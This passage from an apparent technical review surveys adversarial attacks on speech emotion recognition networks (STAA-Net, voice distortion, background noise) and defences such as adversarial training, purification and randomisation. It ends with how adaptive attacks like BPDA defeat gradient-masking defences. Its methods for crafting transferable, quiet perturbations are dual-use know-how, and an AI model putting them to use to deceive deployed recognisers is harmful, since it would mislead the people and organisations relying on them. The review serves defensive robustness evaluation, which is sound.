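The experiments used three convolutional networks of 4, 16 and 50 layers, trained to recognise seven emotions in the Italian corpus DEMoS. The paper gives no scores on unaltered speech, but Facchinetti and colleagues report an unweighted average recall (UAR) of about 80% for an earlier study that used the same types of network and the same corpus. Guessing gives 14%. An attacker trained only on the 4-layer network cut that network's UAR to 21.9%, but left the 50-layer network at 54.5%. An attacker trained only on the 50-layer network cut that network's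 UAR to 20.7%, but left the 4-layer network at 56.0%. Attacks transferred to a different network therefore removed perhaps a third of its performance, while direct attacks removed most of it.

The lifelong-learning method helped the attacker in only one of the two training orders. When the attacker trained on the 4-layer and then the 16-layer network, the unseen 50-layer network scored 46.9% under attack, compared with 54.7% without the penalty. In the reverse order, the unseen 4-layer network scored 54.1%, slightly worse for the attacker than the 53.0% without the penalty. Ren and colleagues also seem to have chosen λ using development results on all three networks, including the supposedly unseen one, which would make the method look better than it is.

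Training an attacker against all three networks at once made it stronger against each of them than training it in sequence, as the lifelong method does. The lifelong method uses less memory, however, because it doesn't have to hold all the targets in memory together.

#### Transfer to self-supervised models

*STAA-Net* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports the results most applicable to current recognisers, because two of its four target models build on wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. The other two, Emo18 and Zhao19, are small networks trained from scratch. All four take waveforms as input, so the attack produces playable sound.

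STAA-Net is again a network that generates perturbations, but it changes only some of the samples. One output, v, says how far each sample should move, up to the limit ε. A second output, m, is a list of zeros and ones that says which samples should move at all. Multiplying them sample by sample gives the perturbation:

δ = v ⊗ m

A sudden switch between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient for training, so the software rounds m only about half the time, at random, and adds a penalty that pulls the unrounded values towards 0 or 1. Other penalties keep the movements small and the number of moved samples low.

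Chang and colleagues trained one generator against Emo18 and another against wav2vec 2.0, and tested each on all four recognisers. For comparison, they also tested PGD, which they limited to 20 steps and a similar share of the samples. The table shows attack success rates on the DEMoS test set, whose speakers did not appear in training.

| Computed on | Attack | Emo18 | Zhao19 | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
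|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emo18 | PGD | 67.8% | 52.7% | 27.7% | 12.6% |
| Emo18 | STAA-Net | 78.5% | 53.6% | 41.3% | 28.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | PGD | 74.2% | 65.1% | 99.1% | 33.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 78.1% | 82.4% | 76.1% | 52.1% |

PGD with full access to wav2vec 2.0 changed 99% of the model's predictions. This large pre-trained model was much more accurate on untouched speech, at 91% compared with 79% for Emo18 and 72% for Zhao19, but it gave no protection against an attacker who had its parameters, at least at this generous budget.

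Such models were harder to fool without direct access. Perturbations computed on the small Emo18 network fooled WavLM only 13% of the time with PGD and 28% with STAA-Net. Those computed on wav2vec 2.0 worked better, at 34% with PGD and 52% with STAA-Net. An attacker who can download a good speech model therefore has an advantage over one who trains a small network.

The success rates seem to leave out recordings that the recogniser already got wrong. On IEMOCAP, where Emo18 was right only about half the time, an attack that changed a single sample had a success rate of 0%, which would be impossible if the original errors counted as successes. If so, STAA-Net's 52% success rate against WavLM would cut the model's accuracy from 92% to about 44%.

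STAA-Net fools the network it was trained on less often than PGD does (76% compared with 99%), but its attacks transfer better to other networks and are faster to generate. Once trained, it needs 0.01 seconds per recording, while PGD needed about half a second to two seconds. STAA-Net also transferred better on IEMOCAP, where its attacks built using wav2vec 2.0 fooled WavLM 46% of the time, compared with 36% for PGD. PGD again did better on the original network, fooling wav2vec 2.0 92% of the time compared with STAA-Net's 65%.

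Limiting the number of altered samples can also lower the success rate. When Chang and colleagues removed the penalty on that number, the generator changed every sample, and its success rate against WavLM rose from 52% to 73%. With the generator trained on Emo18, however, removing the penalty lowered the success rate from 28% to 8%. The Emo18 generator's success rate against WavLM also varied between groups of speakers, from 54% on the validation speakers to 28% on the test speakers, so any single transfer rate here is a rough estimate.

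All four recognisers and the generator were trained on the same labelled recordings. A real attacker would seldom have the target's training data, so success rates would probably be lower. However, Chang and colleagues did not test the case that should suit an attacker best, in which the target uses the same downloaded model as the attacker but with different emotion training.

The more recent *SIGMA* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the features that a self-supervised model produces from speech. The attack first computes a saliency map, which scores each feature by how much it influenced the recogniser's answer, and uses the map to create a mask. It then changes only the features inside the mask, by no more than a fixed amount. Computing the mask takes time, but the attacker can reuse it for other recognisers and other sparse attacks.

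On IEMOCAP and TESS, Sun and colleagues found that SIGMA's success rates were competitive with those of other sparse attacks under the same budgets. They describe deliberately trading some success for "explanation consistency", meaning how stable the explanation of the recogniser's answer remains under attack. An attacker might accept this trade-off if someone at the company reviews explanations as well as labels. SIGMA shares the main limitation of spectrogram attacks, which is that a caller cannot edit the features directly. TESS is also an easy test because it is small and uniform.

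### Distorting the voice without a model

Some attackers need no network. For example, an early attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (2018) mixed faint real-world noise into the speech. In *Black-box adversarial attacks through speech distortion for speech emotion recognition*, Gao, Yan and Dong (2022) used three voice-changing methods from research on hiding a speaker's identity.

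The first method stretches or squeezes the frequency axis, as if the speaker had a longer or shorter vocal tract. The second, the McAdams transformation, moves the resonances of the voice. It represents each resonance as an angle θ, where π is the highest frequency in the recording, and replaces θ with θ^α. With 16,000 samples per second and α = 0.8, a resonance at 1,000 Hz moves up to about 1,206 Hz, and one at 3,000 Hz moves down to about 2,903 Hz. The third method smooths rapid changes in loudness at each frequency.

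Gao and colleagues applied these three methods to IEMOCAP recordings covering four emotions and tested three recognisers, whose accuracy on unaltered speech was 64%, 78% and 78%. The McAdams transformation at α = 0.8 reduced accuracy to 9.8%, 10.5% and 8.7%. The other two methods, at the settings Gao and colleagues preferred, reduced it to between 11% and 15%.

These numbers are hard to accept as they stand. A recogniser that guesses among four emotions, or always gives the same one, is right about a quarter of the time when each emotion counts equally. To score below 10%, it must still detect the emotion but give a different label almost every time. A distortion that doesn't depend on the recogniser has no obvious way to cause that. Yet all three recognisers fell far below 25% under all three methods, and raising α had nearly the same effect as lowering it.

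The processing itself does not seem to cause the errors, because accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original with α = 1, which leaves the resonances in place. But changing α from 1 to 0.95 lowered accuracy to about 20%. Gao and colleagues do not explain the below-chance scores, and the accuracy formulas they print are for a task with two classes, not four. A table showing which emotions the recognisers mistook for one another would help explain these scores. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer to conclude only that recognisers trained on normal voices can fail on altered ones.

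An adversarial example should leave the emotion unchanged for a human listener, but moving the resonances or smoothing the loudness of a voice may also change how angry or sad it sounds. If people would also hear a different emotion, the recogniser's new answer is not clearly a mistake. Gao and colleagues checked only whether the words could still be recognised. A transcription system made errors on 11.2% of the words in the original recordings and on 17.5% after the McAdams transformation at α = 0.8, so the speech stayed fairly intelligible to a machine.

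### Listeners and loudspeakers

Among the studies from 2017 to 2024, only Gong and Poellabauer report a formal listening test. They did not ask whether listeners noticed noise, and telling sadness from anger is easy for a person. Facchinetti and colleagues listened to their attacked recordings but report no controlled test. Ren and colleagues measured only the numerical difference between spectrograms.

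Chang and colleagues consider their perturbations on DEMoS imperceptible at an SNR of about 17 dB because earlier work put the threshold near 20 dB. They acknowledge that human evaluation would give a fuller picture. Their SNR compares the highest peak of the speech with the highest peak of the perturbation, which is not the usual measure, and speech has peaks far above its average level.

A peak-based SNR of 17.2 dB corresponds to roughly 10 dB by energy. This assumes that the speech peaks at six times its average amplitude, and that the perturbation sits at its limit in the 13% of samples that STAA-Net changed when it trained on wav2vec 2.0. At 10 dB, the perturbation has about a hundred times as much energy, relative to the speech, as the 30 dB budget of Mousavi and colleagues allows. Most people would probably hear it, at least in the pauses. The success rates in the STAA-Net table therefore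 apply to noisy recordings, and a nearly silent perturbation might transfer much less often.

Gong and Poellabauer, Facchinetti and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues all fed their altered data directly to the recogniser. None reports playing an attack through a loudspeaker and re-recording it with a microphone. This omission matters a great deal for a caller, but little for the call-centre employee or the job applicant, who both hand over files.

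*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists attacks on transcription and speaker verification from 2015 to 2023 that it classes as physical rather than digital. These attacks show that an attack can work outside a computer file, but they give no success rate for emotion recognition. If Qin and colleagues' transcription results with simulated echoes also hold for emotion recognition, a perturbation may have to be loud enough to hear if it is to work when played in a room.

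Chang and colleagues argue that STAA-Net's speed would let an attacker perturb someone's speech as it happens. The computation is fast enough, but in their experiments the generator received complete recordings of 6 or 8.7 seconds. On a live call, the attacker would have to wait for that much speech, and by then the recogniser would have received it. An attacker could avoid this wait by preparing a single perturbation in advance that works on any recording, which Ren and colleagues name as future work.

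## What do training on attacked speech and cleaning the input achieve?

A developer can train the recogniser on attacked recordings, or process each recording before the recogniser receives it. SER researchers began testing both in 2018. In most of their experiments, the defended system recovered much of the accuracy that the attack had removed, sometimes without losing accuracy on ordinary speech. However, the attacks were often mild, and most of the attackers did not try to get around the defence.

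### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues, whose PGD attack takes many small steps along the gradient, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here, θ is the network's parameters, Δ is the set of perturbations the budget allows, and E is the average over the training recordings. The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss J the most, and the developer's outer problem is to find parameters that keep the loss low despite that perturbation.

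Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by running an attack such as FGSM or PGD on the current network for each batch of recordings. It then computes the loss on the attacked recordings, using their original labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The attack starts from scratch on the next batch because the old perturbations suited the old parameters. With a 20-step PGD attack, each update takes 21 runs of backpropagation instead of one.

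In the toy recogniser, moving every sample by 0.001 took the angry clip's score from 0.3 to −0.18. Halving the weights and the constant wouldn't help, because it would halve the clip's original score along with the attack's effect. Suppose instead that training on attacked speech zeroes the 30,000 weights that do least to separate anger from calm. With 18,000 weights left, the attacker can lower the score by only 0.18 instead of 0.48. If the clip's score before the attack drops from 0.3 to 0.25, the attack can lower it only to 0.07, and the label stays "angry".

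However, those 30,000 weights did carry some information, so another angry clip that used to score 0.03 might now fall below zero without any attack. Adversarial training can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary speech, and a defence is hard to judge without knowing that accuracy.

The result also depends on the attack used in training. If the attack misses the worst perturbations, the network never learns to withstand them.

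### Attacked spectrograms in the training set

Ren, Baird and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and protecting against adversarial attacks for deep speech-based emotion recognition models*, tested adversarial training on DEMoS. They used the same seven emotions and three types of network as the paper on the lifelong-learning attack, which has the same first author. The networks were CNN-4, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, where the number is the layer count. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data.

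Ren and colleagues attacked the log-Mel spectrograms with FGSM, using ε from 0.02 to 0.10. In one example with ε = 0.04, a network gave an angry clip a probability of 0.87 for "anger" before the attack and 0.96 for "happiness" after it. They report the undefended networks' UAR under attack only in a graph, where it starts at about 80% and falls as ε grows.

They compared two training losses. The "vanilla" loss gives equal weight to each clean spectrogram x and its attacked version x′:

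0.5 · J(x, y) + 0.5 · J(x′, y)

The similarity-based loss adds a penalty for treating the two versions differently:

0.4 · J(x, y) + 0.4 · J(x′, y) + 0.2 · ‖v − v′‖

The vectors v and v′ are the features that the network computes from x and x′ just before it chooses a label. If the two are nearly equal, the labels will usually match. In both cases, training used only clean speech for the first 1,000 of the 10,000 iterations, then introduced attacked spectrograms.

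The table gives the test-set UAR for clean speech before the slash and for attacked speech after it. Each row appears to use the same ε in training and in the test attack.

| Training | ε | CNN-4 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 83.6% / graph only | 81.3% / graph only | 83.6% / graph only |
| Vanilla | 0.02 | 85.6% / 80.0% | 81.7% / 77.4% | 84.7% / 80.6% |
| Vanilla | 0.04 | 87.1% / 74.9% | 85.0% / 75.5% | 85.5% / 78.3% |
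| Vanilla | 0.06 | 86.9% / 67.1% | 83.9% / 67.2% | 87.8% / 77.0% |
| Vanilla | 0.08 | 85.8% / 54.0% | 85.5% / 71.0% | 86.7% / 75.6% |
| Vanilla | 0.10 | 88.0% / 57.0% | 84.5% / 67.8% | 87.0% / 71.6% |
| Similarity | 0.02 | 79.7% / 78.4% | 79.8% / 77.1% | 82.3% / 82.1% |
| Similarity | 0.04 | 82.5% / 76.9% | 79.8% / 75.9% | 84.2% / 82.0% |
| Similarity | 0.06 | 82.4% / 73.1% | 78.8% / 72.8% | 83.9% / 81.5% |
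| Similarity | 0.08 | 80.6% / 67.4% | 80.3% / 71.4% | 65.3% / 55.0% |
| Similarity | 0.10 | 75.2% / 58.5% | 73.4% / 49.8% | 83.3% / 76.9% |

Vanilla training raised the clean UAR in all 15 cases. Ren and colleagues credit the larger and more varied training set for this. Adding random noise to the training data did not have the same effect, as the best UAR was 83.3%. In contrast, when Mousavi and colleagues adversarially trained all of wav2vec 2.0 on IEMOCAP, its clean accuracy fell by about five percentage points.

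In the tests, the similarity loss lowered the clean UAR in 13 of 15 cases, although both losses improve results on clean speech according to the abstract. But on attacked speech, the similarity loss gave a higher UAR than vanilla training in 11 of 15 cases. With VGG-16 at ε = 0.04, the UAR gap between clean and attacked speech was 2.2 points under the similarity loss, compared with 7.2 under vanilla training.

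VGG-16 fell sharply to 65.3% at ε = 0.08 but rose again at 0.10, so training may have been unstable. Ren and colleagues report one result per setting and don't show how much results vary across repeated runs, so differences of a percentage point or two are hard to interpret.

More training data also seems to help. The networks scored on the development set were trained on about 3,000 clips, while those scored on the test set were trained on about 6,000. Under attack, every vanilla-trained network did better on the test set, by up to 15 points. The two sets contain different speakers, so the extra data may not fully explain the gap.

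Ren and colleagues describe a white-box attacker but do not report whether they recomputed FGSM on each defended network or reused perturbations computed on an undefended one. Reusing perturbations would test only transfer. In either case, the attacker took a single step of a size the defender had prepared for.

### Does the training speech have to be attacked?

Some of the benefit might come from any extra variety in the training data. Latif, Rana and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-corpus Setting*, trained a deeper network without any attacked speech. They added copies of each recording at 0.9 and 1.1 times the original speed, and used a technique called mixup, which blends two training examples and their labels:

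x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.7, for instance, an angry and a sad spectrogram become one example that is 70% angry and 30% sad.

Without augmentation, the network had a UAR of 64.1% on four IEMOCAP emotions. FGSM with ε = 0.08 cut that to 35.2%, and BIM cut it to 32.8%. With both kinds of augmentation, the network scored 44.0% under FGSM and 37.4% under BIM. Augmentation therefore recovered about 9 of the 29 points lost to FGSM, but under 5 of the 31 lost to BIM. Latif and colleagues do not report the clean UAR with augmentation.

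Their network was also fragile to begin with. Adding recordings of kitchens, traffic and other everyday noise at an SNR of 20 dB lowered the unaugmented network's UAR to 37.1%, almost as far as FGSM did.

*Multitask Learning from Augmented Auxiliary Data for Improving Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) goes further by training the network to identify how the software altered each clip and to reconstruct the spectrogram, as well as to recognise emotions. The two extra tasks don't need emotion labels, so the researchers could add 100 hours of ordinary read speech.

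On IEMOCAP, this raised the UAR from 42.5% to 47.5% under FGSM and from 35.8% to 40.6% under BIM, again with ε = 0.08. The clean UAR also rose, from 64.3% to 68.7%, so the gains under attack (5.0 and 4.8 points) are barely larger than the gain on clean speech (4.4 points). The method seems to have produced a better recogniser whose UAR falls about as much under attack as the old one's. Neither this paper nor Latif and colleagues' paper reports whether the researchers recomputed the attacks for each network, though both describe gradient-based attacks.

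These gains are small compared with those of Ren and colleagues, but the corpora, networks and spectrogram settings differ. Training the same network with mixup alone and with attacked speech alone would give a fairer comparison.

### Background noise as the attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, by Latif, Rana and Qadir, compares three defences against an attack made without using the recogniser. The paper argued that gradient attacks were hard to apply to SER because the software first converts speech into acoustic features. Later attacks got around this by backpropagating through the spectrogram calculation. However, the paper used eGeMAPS, a set of hand-designed voice measurements whose calculation is harder to backpropagate through.

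The attack mixes speech with noise recorded in a café, a meeting or a station. Software estimates the background noise already present in an utterance and adjusts the new noise δ to the same mean and variance. It then adds ε · δ to the utterance, with ε between 0.1 and 2. At the highest setting, the added noise has about twice the amplitude of the existing noise.

Besides Gong and Poellabauer's listening test, the early literature includes one by Latif, Rana and Qadir, in which five listeners compared 200 attacked clips with the originals. The listeners could not tell 96% of the IEMOCAP clips and 91% of the FAU-AIBO clips from the originals. Latif, Rana and Qadir report that the attack succeeded on 72% of the IEMOCAP clips and 79% of the FAU-AIBO clips. They used clips with various values of ε and do not break down the answers by ε, so the test doesn't establish how noticeable the noise was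 at ε = 2, where it did the most damage.

The recogniser was an LSTM network that sorted speech into positive and negative emotions. Without an attack, its error rate was 31.7% on FAU-AIBO and 43.6% on IEMOCAP, the latter only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Noise at ε = 2 raised the error rates to as much as 56.9% on FAU-AIBO and 66.9% on IEMOCAP.

As with the voice distortions of Gao and colleagues, these results are worse than guessing, which is strange for an attack that doesn't depend on the recogniser. The paper doesn't explain this. Its error rates without a defence also differ between the tests of two of the defences, as the table shows.

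| Corpus | Noise | Attacked, no defence | Random noise added in training | Attacked, no defence (cleaning test) | Cleaned by a generative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAU-AIBO | Café | 56.9% | 54.0% | 68.8% | 38.3% |
| FAU-AIBO | Meeting | 52.6% | 49.2% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| FAU-AIBO | Station | 53.6% | 48.5% | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| IEMOCAP | Café | 64.6% | 56.7% | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| IEMOCAP | Meeting | 63.9% | 52.6% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
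| IEMOCAP | Station | 66.9% | 60.9% | 69.9% | 46.2% |

Adding random noise to the training recordings lowered the error rate by 3 to 11 points. Latif, Rana and Qadir also trained on attacked examples, which replaced 10% to 100% of the training data. The error rate fell as that share grew and ended between those of the other two defences, but the paper shows this only in graphs. This version of adversarial training skips the inner maximisation, which would search for the noise that hurts the current network most.

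The cleaning defence uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G takes the features z of an attacked utterance and tries to produce clean ones. The discriminator D receives either genuine clean features x or the generator's output, and estimates the probability that they are genuine. Training pursues

min over G of max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

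Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity by telling the two kinds apart, and adjusts the generator to lower it by producing features that pass as genuine. The software updated the discriminator twice for each generator update. The recogniser then classified the cleaned features.

The formula doesn't require the generator to preserve each utterance's emotion, so it could turn a noisy angry clip into features of a calm one and still fool the discriminator. In practice it mostly preserved the emotion, perhaps because it was pre-trained. After cleaning, the error rates were within 7 points of those on unattacked speech for every type of noise.

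This result is less surprising given that the generator was trained on café, meeting and station noise, the same three kinds used in the test. Latif, Rana and Qadir acknowledge that both the GAN and adversarial training require knowing the exact type of attack in advance. They do not report results on a fourth noise, on a gradient-based attack or on clean speech after any of the defences, and their attacker did not account for the GAN. The experiment therefore supports learned noise reduction for emotion recognition, but it provides much less evidence about defence against an adversary who can choose the noise.

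### Cleaning without knowing the attack

Purification means processing an input to remove a perturbation before the model classifies it. With a purifier P and a recogniser f, the system's output for an attacked recording x + δ is f(P(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ). A developer can put a purifier in front of an existing recogniser without having to retrain the recogniser for each new attack.

Su and Lee (2022), in *Vaccinating SER to Neutralize Adversarial Attacks with Self-Supervised Augmentation Strategy*, addressed the GAN's dependence on known noise by training a single purifier without specifying the attack in advance. Self-supervised training of a purifier typically means distorting clean recordings in many ways and training the network to restore the originals, in the hope that it will also undo unfamiliar distortions. This requires no emotion labels.

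The toy recogniser illustrates a limit to that hope. If a purifier evenly removes 90% of the adversarial perturbation's amplitude, the remaining tenth still shifts the score by 0.048, far more than the full random distortion did. That shift wouldn't change the label of the clip that scores 0.3, but it would change the label of one that scores 0.04. A purifier can therefore make a recording sound clean and still leave enough of the perturbation to change its label.

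Su and Lee tested their purifier on IEMOCAP against two gradient-based attacks at several strengths. They report robust protection, and they measured "protection efficacy" and "recovery rate" as well as the usual scores. Separate measures like these are useful because a purifier can introduce errors as well as correct them. If an attack makes the recogniser misclassify 60 of 100 recordings, a purifier that corrects 45 of the 60 but spoils 10 of the other 40 leaves 75 correct. One that corrects 35 and spoils none also leaves 75 correct, but a clinic that worries about new errors might prefer it.

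The paper's abstract gives no error rates and does not mention the effect on clean speech. It states that the purifier was trained without knowledge of the attack type, but not whether the attacker knew about the purifier.

In a doctoral thesis at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, Su (2023), in *Building a Robust Speech Emotion Recognition using Cycle-GAN-based Data Augmentation*, added a second idea, which is to clean hardest where the recogniser is most easily misled. The gradient can identify those places. If the loss changes sharply with one value in the input and hardly at all with another, a leftover perturbation in the first value does more harm. A purifier could weight its errors accordingly:

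Σᵢ wᵢ · (P(x′)ᵢ − xᵢ)²

In this illustration, the weight wᵢ is large where the gradient is large. Su's module seems to use a similar weighting, since Su describes it as strengthening the purification of "easily-poisoned locations" and the thesis analyses a gradient-aware weight matrix. Random distortions treat all values alike, so this weighting would address part of the problem with the remaining tenth of the perturbation.

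Adding a purifier alters how the output depends on the original input, so the whole system may be sensitive to different changes in the speech than the recogniser alone. An attacker who has both parts would look for changes that affect the whole system.

Su reports significant improvements over earlier models and proposes a new metric for comparing defences. The thesis tests both performance on clean speech and defensive ability, but its abstract gives no figures for either and does not state whether the attacks were designed to account for the purifier.

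### Training across devices and randomising the input

A company may be unable to collect more emotional speech for training because users do not want their recordings to leave their phones. Federated learning avoids this problem by training the model on users' devices. A server sends the current model to each device, which trains it on local recordings and returns the new parameters. The server then averages these parameters to produce the next model.

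*Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chang, Laridi and colleagues, 2022) added two defences to this process. One is adversarial training on each device. At the start of a round, the device randomly splits its recordings into two halves, attacks one half using its latest local model, and trains on both halves. The first round uses only clean speech because there is no trained model to attack yet.

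The other defence, randomisation, acts when the system classifies a recording. It stretches the spectrogram from 373 by 64 cells to a random size of up to 379 by 65, then pads the edges to reach 380 by 66. An FGSM or PGD perturbation assigns a specific change to each cell, but stretching and padding shift many of those changes slightly, so they no longer match the gradient that produced them. Speech patterns stay recognisable because a rising pitch looks much the same when it is slightly longer or a few cells to the right.

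Chang and colleagues tested FGSM, PGD and DeepFool on DEMoS. They set a limit of ε = 0.05 for FGSM and PGD, and allowed PGD and DeepFool up to five steps. For each attack, they trained a separate defended model on examples from that attack, with the same settings. The table gives the UAR after 300 rounds.

| System and speech | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, attacked | 20.8% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
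| Randomisation only, attacked | 47.9% | 41.6% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial training only, attacked | 89.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Both defences, attacked | 90.2% | 89.2% | 72.3% |
| Adversarial training only, clean | 96.0% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Both defences, clean | 95.3% | 95.1% | 94.6% |

The model scored 94.1% on clean speech without defences and 92.8% with randomisation. Adding adversarial training to randomisation raised the score above 94.1%. The scores are high partly because the same speakers appear in training and testing, which makes the test easier than that of Ren and colleagues. Chang and colleagues chose this split because they had in mind a personal device that keeps hearing the same user.

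Adversarial training provided nearly all the protection against FGSM and PGD, with randomisation adding only 0.4 and 1.9 points respectively. Against DeepFool, adversarial training did not help at all, and the gain came from randomisation. Chang and colleagues attribute this to DeepFool fitting its perturbation too closely to one model.

A simpler explanation is that DeepFool has no limit on the size of its change, only a maximum number of steps, so it will usually succeed against any network. FGSM and PGD do have a size limit, and a defended network can keep its answer when they reach it. Adversarial training could still have helped despite the UAR of 2% if DeepFool had to make a larger change than before, but Chang and colleagues do not report those sizes.

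This also explains why randomisation looked so effective. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two labels, and here it overshot its estimate of the necessary change by only 2%, so almost any disturbance might push the recording back across the boundary. Stretching and padding would probably weaken the attack much less if it overshot by 50%, but it would then need a larger perturbation.

Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the trained model. This is reasonable in federated learning, where the server sends the model to every participating device and any participant could keep it. The attacks on the adversarially trained models apparently used those models' own gradients. DeepFool's near-total success supports this, because such small perturbations would be unlikely to transfer so well from another model.

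The attacker did not know about the randomisation, however. The software computed each attack on the original spectrogram and randomised the result afterwards. These settings allow only 175 combinations of size and position, assuming the padding can fall on either side. An attacker who knew the scheme could search for one perturbation that works on most of them. Chang and colleagues did not test such an attacker, or one using an attack different from the one in training, which they leave to future work.

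### What each defence faced

The table below summarises these tests. An attacker who can compute gradients through a defence can adapt the attack to it, so tests without such an attacker may make the defence look safer than it is. The scores can't be used to rank the defences because the tests used different corpora and attack budgets.

| Defence | Attacks tested | Could the attacker compute gradients through the defence? | Clean speech | Attacked speech |
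|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in training (Latif, Rana and Qadir) | Café, meeting and station noise | Attack used no gradients | Not reported | Error 49–54% (FAU-AIBO), 53–61% (IEMOCAP) |
| Training on the attack noise (Latif, Rana and Qadir) | Same three noises | Attack used no gradients | Not reported | Error falls; graph only |
| Cleaning by a GAN (Latif, Rana and Qadir) | Same three noises | Attack used no gradients | Not reported | Error 35–38% (FAU-AIBO), 46–49% (IEMOCAP) |
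| Vanilla adversarial training, VGG-16 (Ren and colleagues) | FGSM | Not reported | UAR 85–88%, up from 84% | UAR 72–81% |
| Similarity-based adversarial training, VGG-16 (Ren and colleagues) | FGSM | Not reported | UAR 65–84%, from 84% | UAR 55–82% |
| Deeper network with mixup and speed changes (Latif and colleagues) | FGSM, BIM | Not reported | Not reported with augmentation | UAR 44% (FGSM), 37% (BIM) |
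| Extra learning tasks and unlabelled speech (*Multitask Learning from Augmented Auxiliary Data*) | FGSM, BIM | Not reported | UAR 69%, up from 64% | UAR 48% (FGSM), 41% (BIM) |
| Self-supervised purifier (Su and Lee) | Two gradient-based attacks | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Improvement; no figure in the abstract |
| Gradient-aware purifier (Su) | Not named in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Tested; no figure in the abstract | Improvement; no figure in the abstract |
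| Federated adversarial training (Chang and colleagues) | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool | Apparently yes | UAR 95–96%, up from 94% | UAR 90%, 87% and 2% |
| Randomisation alone (Chang and colleagues) | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool | No | UAR 93%, down from 94% | UAR 48%, 42% and 71% |
| Federated adversarial training with randomisation (Chang and colleagues) | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool | Through the trained network, but not the randomisation | UAR 95%, up from 94% | UAR 90%, 89% and 72% |

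## Why do defences that stop a fixed attack fail against an attacker who knows them?

Most tests of SER defences used attackers who ignored the defence. Work on image classifiers shows that such tests can be misleading. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand attackers with full knowledge. They defeated six completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen newer defences and got around all of them, even though nearly all the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks themselves.

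These failures have several causes. A network may learn the traces of the attack it trained on. A defence may hide the gradient without moving the boundary between labels. It may also rely on a secret, or on a random choice that an attacker can average over.

### Learning the traces of one attack

The clearest speech example comes from speaker identification. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which of 40 people is talking, using FGSM examples with ε = 0.1 on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. The network then identified the speaker in 96.1% of recordings attacked in the same way, but in only 46.4% of unaltered ones. Under BIM, which takes several small steps, its accuracy was 37.5% at ε = 0.1 and 22.2% at ε = 0.01.

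A network that does twice as well on attacked speech as on clean speech has learned something about the attack. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the pattern of positive and negative changes may reveal that label. The training also helped very little, because the undefended network still scored 93.4% under this FGSM attack.

Training on PGD examples with ε = 0.001 worked much better. It raised accuracy under BIM at that ε from 2.3% to 90.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 100% to 97.2%. Most of this protection was lost when the attacker's ε was ten times larger than the one used in training, and accuracy dropped to 19.8%.

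A weak training attack can even cancel the benefit of adversarial training. Thermometer encoding, a defence for images, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, using an attack they had designed for the encoding, and measured a robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30% with a better attack, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in several later defences that were combined with adversarial training.

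### Hiding the gradient

The toy recogniser from earlier shows how a defence can pass a test while leaving the weakness in place. Its 48,000 weights are +0.01 or −0.01, and moving every sample by 0.001 in the worst direction took one angry clip's score from 0.3 to −0.18. Suppose the developer now rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 0.002 before scoring:

s(x) = w · q(x) + b, where q(x) = 0.002 · round(x / 0.002)

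A tiny change to a sample almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is then zero, and returns the recording unchanged. A developer who ran only this test would find no successful attacks.

The attacker now adds the old perturbation, which was computed on the recogniser without rounding and moves each sample by half a rounding step. If the samples are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, about half of them cross a threshold and change by the full step of 0.002, while the others round back to their previous values. The score falls by about 24,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.48, the same as before. Random variation in how many samples cross typically changes this by only about 0.002, so the label still becomes "calm".

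An attacker who knows about the rounding can do better still by moving only the samples that are close enough to a threshold, and moving each one just past it. This achieves the same 0.48 with about a sixth of the energy, which makes the perturbation almost 8 dB quieter.

In a real network, an attacker usually has to compute many gradients with the defence in place. Athalye and colleagues do this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the recording through the complete system, including the rounding, to get the loss. During backpropagation, the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding barely changes its input, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns the input unchanged:

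∇ₓ f(q(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at q(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. On images, Athalye and colleagues used this method against JPEG compression and coarser brightness levels. They combined it with averaging to beat randomised clean-up methods from the same paper, cutting accuracy under the strongest from over 60% to 0%.

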